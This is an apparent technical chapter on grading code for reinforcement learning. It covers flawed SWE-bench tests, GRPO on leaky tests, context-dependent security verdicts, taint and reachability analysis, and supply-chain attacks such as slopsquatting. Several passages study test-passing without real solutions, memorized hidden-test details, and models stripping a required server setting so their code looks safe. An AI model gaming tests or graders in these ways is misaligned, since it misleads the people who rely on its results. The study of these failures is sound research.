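Those 49 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen a larger set and keep the tasks that looked fair. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

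In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that were not in the description. In one task, for example, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description covered. The description of one mathematics task covers a single missing root, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three separate issues. Another 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

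OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the overall rate is at least about 16% if the engineers judged correctly. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests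 that accept incomplete fixes rather than reject correct ones. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

In training, a wrongful rejection gives a correct program the same reward as a broken one. If every sample in a GRPO group fails, the task only wastes computing time. If one sample happens to use the expected function name, GRPO makes that program more likely and equally correct ones less likely. Such tests can also reward memorized details. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In a related task from the web framework Django, the model's reasoning included a parameter from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the description did not explicitly request.

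Stricter tests can wrongly reject correct programs even as they stop accepting wrong ones. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known wrong patches, and of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference fix. Running every new test on a trusted solution catches these bad tests, but a test that accepts the reference can still reject a different correct program, as the `get_annotation` test does.

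### Training on leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that training a model on tests that accept some wrong programs did almost no harm. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO on the same 250 exercises. One copy's reward came from the original tests and the other's from the additional tests alone. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 training steps per run.

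Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the threshold for a meaningful difference before seeing the results. The comparison used the pass rate on 292 held-out MBPP exercises, always scored with additional tests. The model trained on the stricter tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The upper confidence bound on that lead was 0.75 points, half the preregistered threshold of 1.5. Both models had improved by roughly 2 to 3 points on these exercises.

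Some incorrect programs passed the original tests. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with these tests than with the stricter ones, with no matching gain on the held-out exercises. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned reward but failed the additional tests, and found that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty additional tests, invalid inputs, differences of convention or time limits, so the stricter suite also produced many wrong results.

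The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why the wrong programs did so little damage. When right and wrong programs both pass, they receive the same advantage, as C and D do, so the update does not favor the wrong one. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the additional tests, so the update reinforced only programs that fail them. But the share of such programs did not grow during training. Zhang also sampled the models before training and found that they already made mostly the same mistakes. The share did not grow in two other small models trained for 800 steps either, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

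These results are compatible with the audit because the two studies measured different things. Rajan counted wrong patches in training data and made no claim about their effect on a model. Zhang measured the effect on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing functions a few lines long, and found no sign that they were exploiting the tests deliberately. A more capable model working on a whole repository, however, has more ways to pass a test without solving the task.

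The training method may matter too. Supervised fine-tuning trained SWE-agent-LM-32B to reproduce any wrong patches in its data, whereas under GRPO a wrong program that passes the tests gets no more reward than a correct one that passes. Neither study compared the two methods on the same incomplete tests.

The average could also hide damage to particular tasks. On the held-out exercises whose original tests were weak, the model trained on stricter tests scored 1.60 points higher. But this is weak evidence, because Zhang ran the comparison after seeing the data and a second model family showed a gap of similar size in the opposite direction.

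The held-out measure is the larger limitation for security. Zhang's exercises are small, self-contained functions, and the additional tests check only whether those functions return the right answers. A model could become more likely to omit a path check or an HTTPS check without scoring lower on these tests.

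## Why security depends on context and on the attacker

A tester can fix the tests for the file-reading task by adding a file name such as `../config/keys.txt`, but no similar addition can fix a security grader that is given only the function. The same function can be safe in one program and exploitable in another, and the grader has to label it the same way in both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

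### One function in two programs

The nightly job and the web page from the file-reading example might call version C, which has no path check, like this:

```python
# Program 1: a nightly job
for name in ("january.txt", "february.txt", "march.txt"):
    archive(read_report(name))

# Program 2: a web page
@app.route("/report")
def show_report():
    return read_report(request.args["name"])
```

Only the web page lets a stranger choose the file name, but the text of C is the same in both programs.

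The size of the resulting error depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose that a share $p$ of all uses of a function is insecure. A grader that labels the function "secure" is wrong about a share $p$ of the uses, and one that labels it "insecure" is wrong about $1-p$. No label can do better than

$$\min(p,\; 1-p).$$

Choosing the label at random does not help. If the grader says "insecure" with probability $q$, its error rate is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$. This is linear in $q$, so it is minimized at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$, where the grader always gives the same label. The random grader also flags secure and insecure uses of this function equally often, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

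If three uses in ten pass a visitor's file name to C, the error rate is at least 30%. A larger or better-trained model would have the same limit, because the text doesn't show whether the file name comes from a visitor.

The limit is low when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. For example, a function that adds two integers is safe in almost any context, while downloading a script over an unencrypted connection and running it is almost always dangerous. So the argument matters only if many real functions lie between these extremes.

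### How many real functions need outside context

Single-function graders are common in research. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function, shown on its own, contains a security flaw.

They then examined the data behind such papers. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable, mostly in C, from each of three popular datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours independently studying every function, using the patch that had changed it and, where one existed, the public vulnerability report. They first asked whether the function had been the source of a vulnerability, and concluded that only 151 of the 300 had. They then asked whether a reader could identify the fault from the function alone, and concluded that this was not possible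 for any of the 151. The researchers' initial labels agreed for 82% of functions on the first question and 98% on the second.

The missing facts were of several kinds. The table gives the lowest and highest share across the three datasets.

| What the function's text leaves open | Share of vulnerable functions |
|---|---|
| What another function does or returns | 43–52% |
| Which values a caller can pass in | 40–47% |
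| Global variables and build settings | 2–10% |
| How the program declares its types | 0–3% |
| The state of the machine it runs on | 0–3% |

A function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, divides by an argument called `num_splits`. It crashes if the argument is zero, but someone reading only the function can't tell whether any caller passes zero.

Risse and colleagues also tried the reverse, taking 90 functions labelled secure and trying to invent a plausible program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. This directly supports the claim that the same code can be safe in one place and exploitable in another, but the test was fairly easy to pass. In the example they print, the invented program makes the function dereference a null pointer, and many C functions will crash if a caller passes them a bad pointer. The result shows that $p$ could be above 0 for most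 functions, but not how often real programs use them insecurely.

*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a lower figure. It used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify whether each of 138 functions with known vulnerabilities could be judged from its body alone. The model classified 99 of them (71.7%) as requiring evidence from elsewhere. In 60% of those cases, the evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one calls, and in 19% it was in a check that a caller does or doesn't make.

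The gap between 71.7% and 100% is too large to be due to chance. If even 2% of vulnerable functions could be judged alone, a random sample of 151 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The figures more likely differ because the two teams asked different questions. Risse and colleagues counted a function as dependent on context if a reader would have to look elsewhere to know that the fault was real. Li and colleagues gave their judge a summary of the confirmed defect along with the function. Someone who already knows that a buffer is too small can often see the overflow in the function's body, and because the defect is confirmed, they don't need to check whether a caller prevents it. A grader at work gets no such summary, so the stricter criterion used by Risse and colleagues fits its situation better. The lower figure also rests on one model's judgement, and Li and colleagues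 report no human check of it. The datasets differ too, though both samples consist mainly of C or C++ code, and neither measures how often vulnerabilities depend on context in Python written by a model.

Even a fix confined to one function may make sense only in context. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another paper by the same group, describes a function in the MariaDB database whose whole body was `return true`. Its return value indicated whether an expression was constant. The query optimizer relied on this value, rearranged queries that it should not have changed, and crashed. In a second case, a function in a Linux driver only released a lock, but some error-handling code caused a fault by calling it with a null pointer.

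Supplying the surrounding code is not enough by itself to make a model more accurate. The same paper reports testing two small models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on three datasets, with and without the text of callers, called functions and global variables. The extra text lowered accuracy in all six comparisons. On PrimeVul, for example, UniXcoder dropped from 56.65% to 54.22%, where guessing would score about 50%. The paper's own system, which selects the most relevant context and trains a larger model on written reasoning about it, reached 67.78%, so it still misjudged roughly one function in three.

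### The attacker is part of the question

Even with the complete program, a grader needs an adversary model to judge whether the program is secure. An adversary model is a statement of what an attacker can send, see and do, and which outcomes count as harm. The verdict on the same program can reverse if only the adversary model changes.

A web page that uses version C is insecure if remote visitors can open it, but harmless if only administrators who are already allowed to read every file can open it.

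An attacker may also observe more than the program's output. Suppose some reports are confidential, and the page uses version D, which has the path check:

```python
def report_page(visitor, name):
    try:
        text = read_report(name)
    except (OSError, ValueError):
        return "not available"
    if not may_read(visitor, name):
        return "not available"
    return text
```

A visitor who asks for `layoffs.txt` gets the same reply whether the report is confidential or doesn't exist. An attacker who only reads replies therefore can't learn whether the report exists, provided that `may_read` is correct. But the server loads a confidential report before refusing to show it, and loads nothing if the report is missing. An attacker who times enough requests may be able to detect the difference and learn that a layoffs report exists. Calling `may_read` first would remove this leak,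 as long as that function takes equally long in both cases.

Real programs have the same fault. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, discuss a vulnerability in PolarLearn's sign-in function (CVE-2026-25222). The function returns the same error code for an unknown user and a wrong password, which is standard practice to stop strangers from discovering who has an account. But it hashes the password only when the user exists, so a stranger can tell from the longer response time that the account exists.

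Version D is vulnerable to a different attacker. It works out the real path, checks it, and then opens the file. Someone who can write to the reports folder could replace the file with a link to `/etc/passwd` between the check and the opening. If the server can read files that this person can't, they can use the page to read them. D is secure against a remote visitor who can only send names, which is the attacker assumed in the earlier table of five versions.

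What counts as harm also depends on policy. Liu and Böhme describe a Java function in PublicCMS, a website management system, that checks whether a payment belongs to the right site before cancelling it, but not whether it belongs to the user who asked. This is a vulnerability (CVE-2026-2010) because one customer should not be able to cancel another's payment. If the site's users were all clerks in one accounts office, the same behaviour might be intended.

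### Faults that no single run reveals

Timing leaks also differ from path traversal in how a grader can detect them by running the program. If version C opens `/etc/passwd` for a visitor, a record of that one run proves the fault. A 40-millisecond reply from `report_page` is harmless if every reply takes 40 milliseconds. The leak is the difference in reply time between a run with the confidential report and a run without it, so no single run can prove it.

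Clarkson and Schneider (2009) made this distinction precise in *Hyperproperties*. They call the record of one execution a trace, and treat a program as the set $T$ of all its traces. Some rules apply to each trace separately. Access control, for example, requires that whoever requests an operation has the right to perform it. Such a rule is a trace property, a set $P$ of permitted traces, and the program obeys it if $T \subseteq P$. An attack that produces one trace outside $P$ shows that the program is insecure.

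Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that removing the commands of users with access to secrets would change nothing that other users observe. Whether one execution trace is acceptable therefore depends on which other traces the program can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call such rules hyperproperties. A hyperproperty specifies which sets of traces are permitted, unlike a trace property, which permits or forbids each trace individually.

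A closely related rule, observational determinism, is easier to apply to the example:

$$\text{for all } t, t' \in T:\quad t_0 =_L t'_0 \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t' .$$

Here $t_0$ is the starting state of a run, including the visitor's request. The sign $=_L$ means that two states look the same to an observer with low clearance, and $\approx_L$ means the same for whole runs. For example, `layoffs.txt` may exist in one run but not in another. The visitor can't see the difference at the start, so the rule requires that the visitor can't see one afterwards either. The page obeys the rule if the visitor sees only the text of replies, but breaks it if the visitor also sees how long they take, because the two runs then look different. $\approx_L$ depends on the attacker's abilities, so the formula is incomplete until somebody specifies them.

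A grader can still check such a rule automatically, but it has to compare two runs. One method, called self-composition, joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, starts both with the same public data and different secrets, and checks that the public results agree. The grader can then check single runs of the combined program instead of pairs of runs of the original. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the approach extends to any rule whose violations can be shown with a fixed number of runs $k$. For example, if a system splits a secret into ten shares and reveals one per run, ten runs are needed to show that it reveals them all.

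This kind of testing doesn't work for some hyperproperties. Certain rules for programs with random or unpredictable behaviour require that other runs be possible, so that an observer can't work out which secret produced what they see. No finite set of runs can refute such a rule, because a missing run might still appear later.

Hyperproperties also explain a second way, besides deleting a `memset`, that a correct translation can damage security. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. An implementation could always output the secret bit. Each of its runs was permitted in the original system, so it passes any check on single runs that the original passed, but it reveals the secret every time.

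### What Rice's theorem rules out

Writers on program analysis often cite Rice's theorem as the reason why no tool can decide whether software is secure. Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof depends on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it eventually stops. To see the connection with security, take a version of C that first runs some other program on fixed data, in isolation, and ignores the result:

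```python
def read_report(name):
    run(program, data)
    with open(os.path.join(REPORTS, name)) as f:
        return f.read()
```

If a visitor supplies the name, this function leaks files only if `run` finishes. No grader can always be right about the leak, because it would also have to determine whether the other program stops, which no grader can do for every program.

Any automatic grader that judges behaviour and always returns an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs, or answer "unknown" for them. These errors need not be common. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem does not forbid deciding the question for particular programs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) adds that people usually analyse programs in specific settings, where the general limit may not be a problem. Designers can also choose which kind of error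 their tools favour. Practical type systems guarantee that no program they accept will break their rules at run time, but they also reject some programs that would have run without trouble. Other tools, which their designers call "soundy", give up a little of that guarantee so that they can handle large programs.

Rice's theorem applies to correctness as well as security. Whether a program returns the right answer for every input is also undecidable, yet developers routinely train models on test results. The compile check avoids this problem because it mostly enforces rules about the program's text.

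The argument about identical functions does not depend on Rice's theorem. Function C has no loops, and anyone can work out what it does with any name. It is hard to grade because the grader lacks facts about the caller and the attacker. A grader with all of those facts would still face the limit that Rice's theorem places on analyzing programs in general.

### Conditional verdicts

One reply to the argument is to make the verdict conditional. The grader could label C "unsafe if an attacker can choose `name` and may not already read the files that the program can read" instead of "secure" or "insecure". Both programs then receive the same label, and it is true of both. The contradiction disappears because the label doesn't depend on who calls the function.

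Program analysts have long used preconditions, which state what must hold when a function starts. The function's author promises correct behaviour only if the precondition holds. Risse and colleagues recommend something similar for trained graders, which could describe the setting in which a function would be vulnerable or build a small program that demonstrates the vulnerability. They also consider letting a grader abstain when the function alone is not enough to judge by. But by their count, a grader that abstained correctly would have given no verdict on any of the 151 vulnerable functions.

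Liu and Böhme built CREED, a conditional grader that consists of a single prompt. The prompt first has a language model list what a function does and infer what its developer must have believed. For the sign-in function, the developer must have believed that a generic error makes an unknown user and a wrong password indistinguishable. The model then judges whether each belief is reasonable and works out when it would fail, such as when response times visibly differ. It reports the cause of each possible fault and the circumstances in which someone could exploit it.

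Liu and Böhme tested CREED with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 functions in ten programming languages, with vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. CREED explained the known fault in 39 of them, compared with 34 for the best of the four other methods. For 33 functions, it reported the fault in the original but not in the patched version, so its reports mostly depended on the defect itself. A second language model matched its reports to the known faults, and Liu and Böhme checked every match by hand.

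The drawback is that CREED produced 310 findings, about eight for each known fault it explained. Many of the other findings may also be real. When Liu and Böhme inspected the first finding for each function, they judged 37 of the 50 correct, including 14 faults they had not been looking for. In ten of the 13 false alarms, CREED had derived the condition correctly, but a caller or another function already prevented it from arising. All 50 functions had a known vulnerability, so these figures don't show how many false alarms ordinary code would produce.

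As those ten cases show, after a conditional verdict someone still has to establish whether the condition holds in the program, usually by tracing where values come from and which paths lead to the code. Reinforcement learning requires this step because the reward is a number, so a verdict like "unsafe if the name is untrusted" has to be converted into one before it can be used for training. A task designer could settle the condition in advance by specifying the caller and the attacker in the task, so that the policy and the grader are given the same facts.

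### Defensive code everywhere

Another reply is to treat C as insecure wherever it appears. D costs only a few more lines, and somebody may connect next year's web page to this year's nightly job. The policy accepts false alarms on purpose. It makes sense when

$$p\, c_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\, c_{\text{alarm}},$$

where $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of leaving an exploitable use in place and $c_{\text{alarm}}$ is the cost of adding a check that nobody needed. If one use in twenty is exposed, and an exposed use costs a hundred times as much as a needless check, the left side is 5 and the right side 0.95.

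The policy also changes what "secure" means. The grader now checks whether the code follows a coding rule, in this case that it contains a path check, and it can judge that correctly from the text alone. This is a reasonable trade-off for many functions, and organizations already write such rules for their programmers.

The trade-off gets worse when the defence interferes with the task. Suppose an office keeps its old reports on another disk, with a link to them in the reports folder. D follows the link, finds that the real location is outside the folder, and blocks access to a file that the office wants people to read.

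BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, requires servers to accept connections on all network addresses so that its tests can reach them from outside their containers. The static analyzer Semgrep warns against this setting, which is good advice for a program on a developer's laptop. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, passed such warnings to three open models while they wrote code. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although they were instructed to put the task first. The resulting server usually can't be reached from outside, so both the functional tests and the attacks fail. It therefore looks safe for much the same reason as version E.

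### Two experts and fifty programs

If security depends on facts that the code doesn't specify, people who make different assumptions about those facts should disagree about the same program. Lunghi and colleagues measured this when they needed human labels to check a language model they were using as a judge. Two software engineering experts, with eight and seven years of experience, independently labelled the same 50 model-written Python programs. Both used the same definition, under which a program is secure if it contains no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

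They agreed on 33 of the 50. The totals that Lunghi and colleagues report are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Second expert: secure | Second expert: not secure |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: secure | 15 | 15 |
| First expert: not secure | 2 | 18 |

Agreement of 66% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. The first expert called 60% of the programs secure and the second 34%, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 47%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the experts covered:

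$$\kappa = \frac{0.66 - 0.468}{1 - 0.468} \approx 0.361 .$$

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

In 15 of the 17 disagreements, the first expert called the program secure and the second did not. If the experts had been careless, the errors should have fallen more evenly in both directions. The pattern suggests that they saw similar risks but had different thresholds for calling a program secure. Lunghi and colleagues attribute the difference to strictness but don't report why one expert was stricter. The experts may have imagined different attackers, since a definition that refers to "the context of the task" leaves readers to assume an attacker when the task doesn't describe one.

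In Risse and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed more often about which functions were vulnerable, with a kappa of 0.64. They had the patch and often a public report of the vulnerability, so they knew a good deal about the real program and what had gone wrong in it. The two studies differed in their code and their questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Disagreement this large limits what a grader's score can mean. On each of the 17 disputed programs, any grader must disagree with one of the two experts. Even if it matched both experts on the other 33, its agreement with them would average only 83%. The language model that Lunghi and colleagues checked agreed with the first expert on 74% of the programs and with the second on 72%. On the disputed programs, it matched one expert nine times and the other eight.

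## Where data comes from and whether an attacker can reach the code

Some verdicts are conditional, such as "unsafe if an attacker can choose `name`". Tools can do much of the checking needed to tell whether the condition holds in a particular program. They trace provenance, or where the program's values and imported packages come from, to determine whether an attacker could have shaped them. They also check reachability, or whether any path from the program's entry points leads to the weak code.

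### Following a value through the program

Taint analysis marks data that an outsider may control as tainted, follows it through the code without running the program, and raises an alert if it reaches somewhere dangerous. It needs lists of sources (places where outside data enters), sinks (operations that are dangerous with outside data) and sanitizers (operations that make the data safe).

Here is the web page again with version C, which has no path check:

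```python
@app.route("/report")
def show_report():
    wanted = request.args["name"]
    return read_report(wanted)

def read_report(name):
    path = os.path.join(REPORTS, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

| Code | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `request.args["name"]` | web request parameters are a source | the value is tainted |
| `wanted = ...` | assignment copies taint | `wanted` is tainted |
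| `read_report(wanted)` | a call passes taint to the parameter | `name` is tainted |
| `os.path.join(REPORTS, name)` | one tainted argument taints the result | `path` is tainted |
| no code between the join and `open` | only a sanitizer removes taint | `path` stays tainted |
| `open(path)` | opening a file is a sink | alert |

In the nightly job, `name` takes its values from three strings in the source code. None of them is tainted, so the analyzer raises no alert. The analyzer correctly gives the same function different verdicts in two programs, which a grader that sees only the function can't do.

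The result is only as good as the lists. Suppose a programmer repairs C by moving D's path comparison into a helper function:

```python
def read_report(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(REPORTS, name))
    if not inside_reports(path):
        raise ValueError("outside the reports folder")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

A visitor can no longer reach files outside the folder. But an analyzer that doesn't recognize `inside_reports` as a check still treats `path` as tainted when it reaches `open`, and raises a false alarm. Listing `os.path.realpath` as a sanitizer would remove the false alarm, but that function only works out where a path leads. The analyzer would therefore also accept code that resolves `../config/keys.txt` and opens it without checking whether it is inside the folder.

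An incomplete list of sources causes misses. Suppose the site lets visitors save the name of a favourite report, and the nightly job uses version C to e-mail it to them:

```python
for user in db.all_users():
    send(user.email, read_report(user.favourite))
```

A visitor who saves `../config/keys.txt` as a favourite receives the keys by e-mail. If the list of sources includes web requests but not database records, the analyzer treats `user.favourite` as clean and raises no alert. Adding every database read to the list would catch this fault but also mark values that only staff can write as untrusted. Choosing the sources therefore requires an assumption about which data an attacker can control. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li and colleagues describe such analyzers as precise where a suitable rule exists, but experts have to write the rules separately for each language.

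### Where packages come from

A program that builds can still import a package with a known vulnerability, or one that an attacker wrote. A successful build shows that a package with the right name exists and, in languages that check this, that it has the functions the program calls, but not who published it or why.

Attackers publish packages under names that resemble popular ones, take over real maintainers' accounts, and exploit the rules that determine which repository an installer uses. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a package called `torchtriton` to the public Python package index. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, kept a component of the same name in its own repository, but the installer used the public copy. People who installed PyTorch's nightly test version that week got a program that sent out files from their machines, including `/etc/passwd` and SSH keys.

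Code models give attackers another way to get harmful code into a program. A model predicts package names as it predicts any other text, so it may import a plausible package that nobody has published, such as `safe_report_paths`. While the name is unregistered, installation fails with an ordinary error. But an attacker who notices that models tend to invent this name can register it, a practice known as slopsquatting, and put anything in the package. If the attacker includes a working path function alongside the harmful code, the program will install, run and pass its tests. The program then gets better build and test verdicts than before, even though its text hasn't changed and it is now dangerous.

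The training sandbox affects what a model learns when its code imports an invented package. If the sandbox has no network access and contains only reviewed packages, the program crashes and fails its tests. A sandbox that installs whatever the program requests could run code that a stranger published under the invented name, then reward the program for it.

Developers check for published vulnerabilities using an inventory called a software bill of materials (SBOM). It lists the packages in a program and their versions, including packages that other packages depend on. A scanner then looks up each version in a database of known vulnerabilities.

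The inventory itself may be incomplete. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran two popular inventory tools on OpenAI's Gym, a reinforcement learning library. Its requirements file names 15 packages, but both tools found only 5 because they skipped any entry that allowed a range of versions. Both tools found 32 packages after Zhou and colleagues generated a lock file, which records the exact version of every package the package manager selected.

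An inventory can also list components that a given machine never installs. In *CAPE*, Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent application. GitHub's automatic inventory of OpenClaw listed 23 versions of one build tool, each for a different type of machine, although a given machine installs only one.

### Present, reachable and exploitable

Even a perfect inventory shows only which vulnerable code is present. Podder and colleagues point out that a version-matching scanner reports the same thing for a library the program loads on every request, a build tool that never reaches production, and a copy whose maintainer fixed the flaw without changing the version number.

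An analyzer can check whether the program could run the vulnerable code by building a call graph, which has a point for every function and an arrow from each function to those it calls. The analyzer follows the arrows from the program's entry points, such as its main function or its web pages. Any function it can get to is reachable.

Reachable vulnerable code may still be harmless. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) counts an application as affected by a library's vulnerability only if a path that an attacker controls leads from the application's exposed surface to the vulnerable code, and the running program can enter a state that triggers the fault.

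| Vulnerable code | Present? | Reachable? | Exploitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| web functions of activesupport in a Ruby project that never loads them | yes | no | no |
| Brotli decompression in MongoDB 8.2.6, default settings | yes | yes | no |
| Heartbleed in nginx 1.4.7 with OpenSSL 1.0.1f | yes | yes | yes |

MongoDB, a database, includes a version of the Brotli compression library with a known vulnerability (CVE-2020-36846). The vulnerable code is linked into the program, and other code in the program has calls that lead to it. But the default setting for compressing network messages lists three other methods, so an attacker who sends messages to a standard installation can't trigger the fault. A call graph doesn't show this because the setting is in a configuration file. The verdict that an attacker can't trigger the fault applies only to that configuration, so an installation with other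 settings would need a new verdict.

Heartbleed meets both conditions. OpenSSL encrypts web connections for the nginx server, and any client could send OpenSSL a short message with a length field that was too large. OpenSSL didn't check the length, so its reply included whatever was next to the message in memory.

Most inventory alerts concern code that is present but not used. Zhou and colleagues inspected 113 alerts by hand in 16 projects written in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby, and confirmed only 9. Ten of the false alerts came from the activesupport case in the table. Keeping only alerts whose vulnerable functions the project used cut the list from 113 to 42 and retained all nine confirmed alerts. The other 33 were false, so the check removes many false alerts but falls well short of a security verdict.

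Automating the check requires knowing which functions are vulnerable. In most languages, that information appears only in the prose of the vulnerability report, if at all. Go is an exception because its vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form. Zhou and colleagues used it on 12 Go projects, and the number of reported vulnerabilities fell from 121 to 31. The number fell from 10 to 1 for the monitoring system Prometheus and from 12 to 6 for the web server Caddy.

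They call this reachability analysis, but their tool only checked whether the vulnerable function was in the compiled program. It didn't trace paths from entry points. The check is a reasonable substitute in Go, because Go's linker leaves out functions it can show are unused. A function that isn't in the program can't run, unless the compiler copied its code into a caller. The 31 remaining cases may include functions that no attacker can reach, so the number of exploitable faults could be much lower.

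Language-model agents can consider settings and attackers as well as calls, but not yet reliably. Barsch and colleagues gave eight models 54 cases, split equally among exploitable vulnerabilities, present but unexploitable ones, and libraries with no known vulnerability. Working alone, the models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on affected and unaffected applications) of 56% to 67%, where giving the same answer every time would score 50%. They did worst on applications whose library had no known vulnerability. Six of the eight models cleared fewer than 34% of these, with "potentially affected" counted as an alarm. The open model Qwen 3.8 achieved the best result, 82%, on a second attempt after receiving reviews from a panel of four models that included itself.

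### When "not reachable" is wrong

A false alert costs somebody the time to dismiss it, whereas a false "not reachable" verdict removes a real fault from view. Static call graphs make this mistake when they can't work out which function a line of code will call. For example, the website might offer several actions through one page:

```python
ACTIONS = {"read": read_report, "delete": delete_report}

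@app.route("/do")
def do_action():
    action = ACTIONS[request.args["action"]]
    return action(request.args["name"])
```

A visitor can make this page call `read_report`, but the call itself names only `action`. An analyzer that can't determine what `action` may hold records no call to `read_report`. It then marks that function as unreachable, along with everything that only `read_report` calls.

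In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two small Python programs to count the functions that static analysis wrongly marked unreachable. For the analysis they used Joern, an open-source tool that turns code into a searchable graph. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, Joern found paths from the entry points to only 11 of 134 functions. The project's own test script ran 86 of the other 123, and further runs brought the total to 113. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran. These counts are minimums, since the remaining functions might run with other input.

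Four missing arrows accounted for 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts. When a user of asciinema types a command, the program picks the matching class, stores it in a variable, creates an object from it and calls that object's `execute` method. Joern didn't connect these steps. Restoring three arrows for the recording and playback commands made 27 of the executed functions reachable. Restoring a fourth, to a recording function that the program passes around as a default value, added 23 more. Correcting all 113 verdicts took 50 arrows, and most of them restored only one function each.

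The errors also affected security alerts. The static analyzer Semgrep had raised six alerts in the two programs, and the call graph labelled five of them unreachable, although all five were in functions that ran. A team that used the call graph to filter alerts would have skipped those five, though the fact that a function runs doesn't show that an attacker could exploit it.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried replacing "not reachable" with "unknown" where the call graph looked incomplete around a function. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five security alerts. The rule covered only the function and its file, while the missing link can be several calls further up. People miss the same calls when they build the graph by hand. Researchers had earlier done this for asciinema, and both their graph and Joern's showed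 66 of the functions as unreachable, although 57 of those functions ran.

These error rates are probably worse than usual, because the study chose programs on which Joern and the handmade graphs disagreed. It also tested only one tool. But the underlying weakness is common in Python. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a comparison on 39 Python projects in which another tool, PyCG, found only 49% of the calls that took place at run time, although most of the missing ones were calls on Python's built-in types. In a similar comparison on 31 Java programs, the median was 88%.

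The Go result is compatible with this, because a linker must keep everything the program might need, while Joern's graph contains only the calls it identified. A linker's verdict that code is unreachable is therefore much safer to trust. Podder and colleagues report that 43.3% of 6,138 reported vulnerabilities in 30 AI agent applications were unreachable, by which they mean that no run of the application could trigger them. This finding calls for more caution, because the applications were written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and a static call graph can't establish that much for such languages.

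### What a training task has to supply

A training task that asks for a single function has no callers or entry points. An analyzer that treats every parameter as tainted will flag C even if the function is meant for the nightly job, while one that treats every parameter as clean will never flag C. Reachability has the same problem, because the function is reachable only if the analyzer counts it as an entry point.

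The author of the task therefore has to specify the caller and the attacker. For the file-reading function, three sentences are enough:

> Any visitor to the website can choose `name`. The program can read every file under `/srv/app`. Returning a file from outside `/srv/app/reports` counts as harm.

C is now insecure and D is secure against such a visitor. These facts should vary between tasks, because if the visitor is hostile in every task, the policy can add the same check everywhere without using the description.

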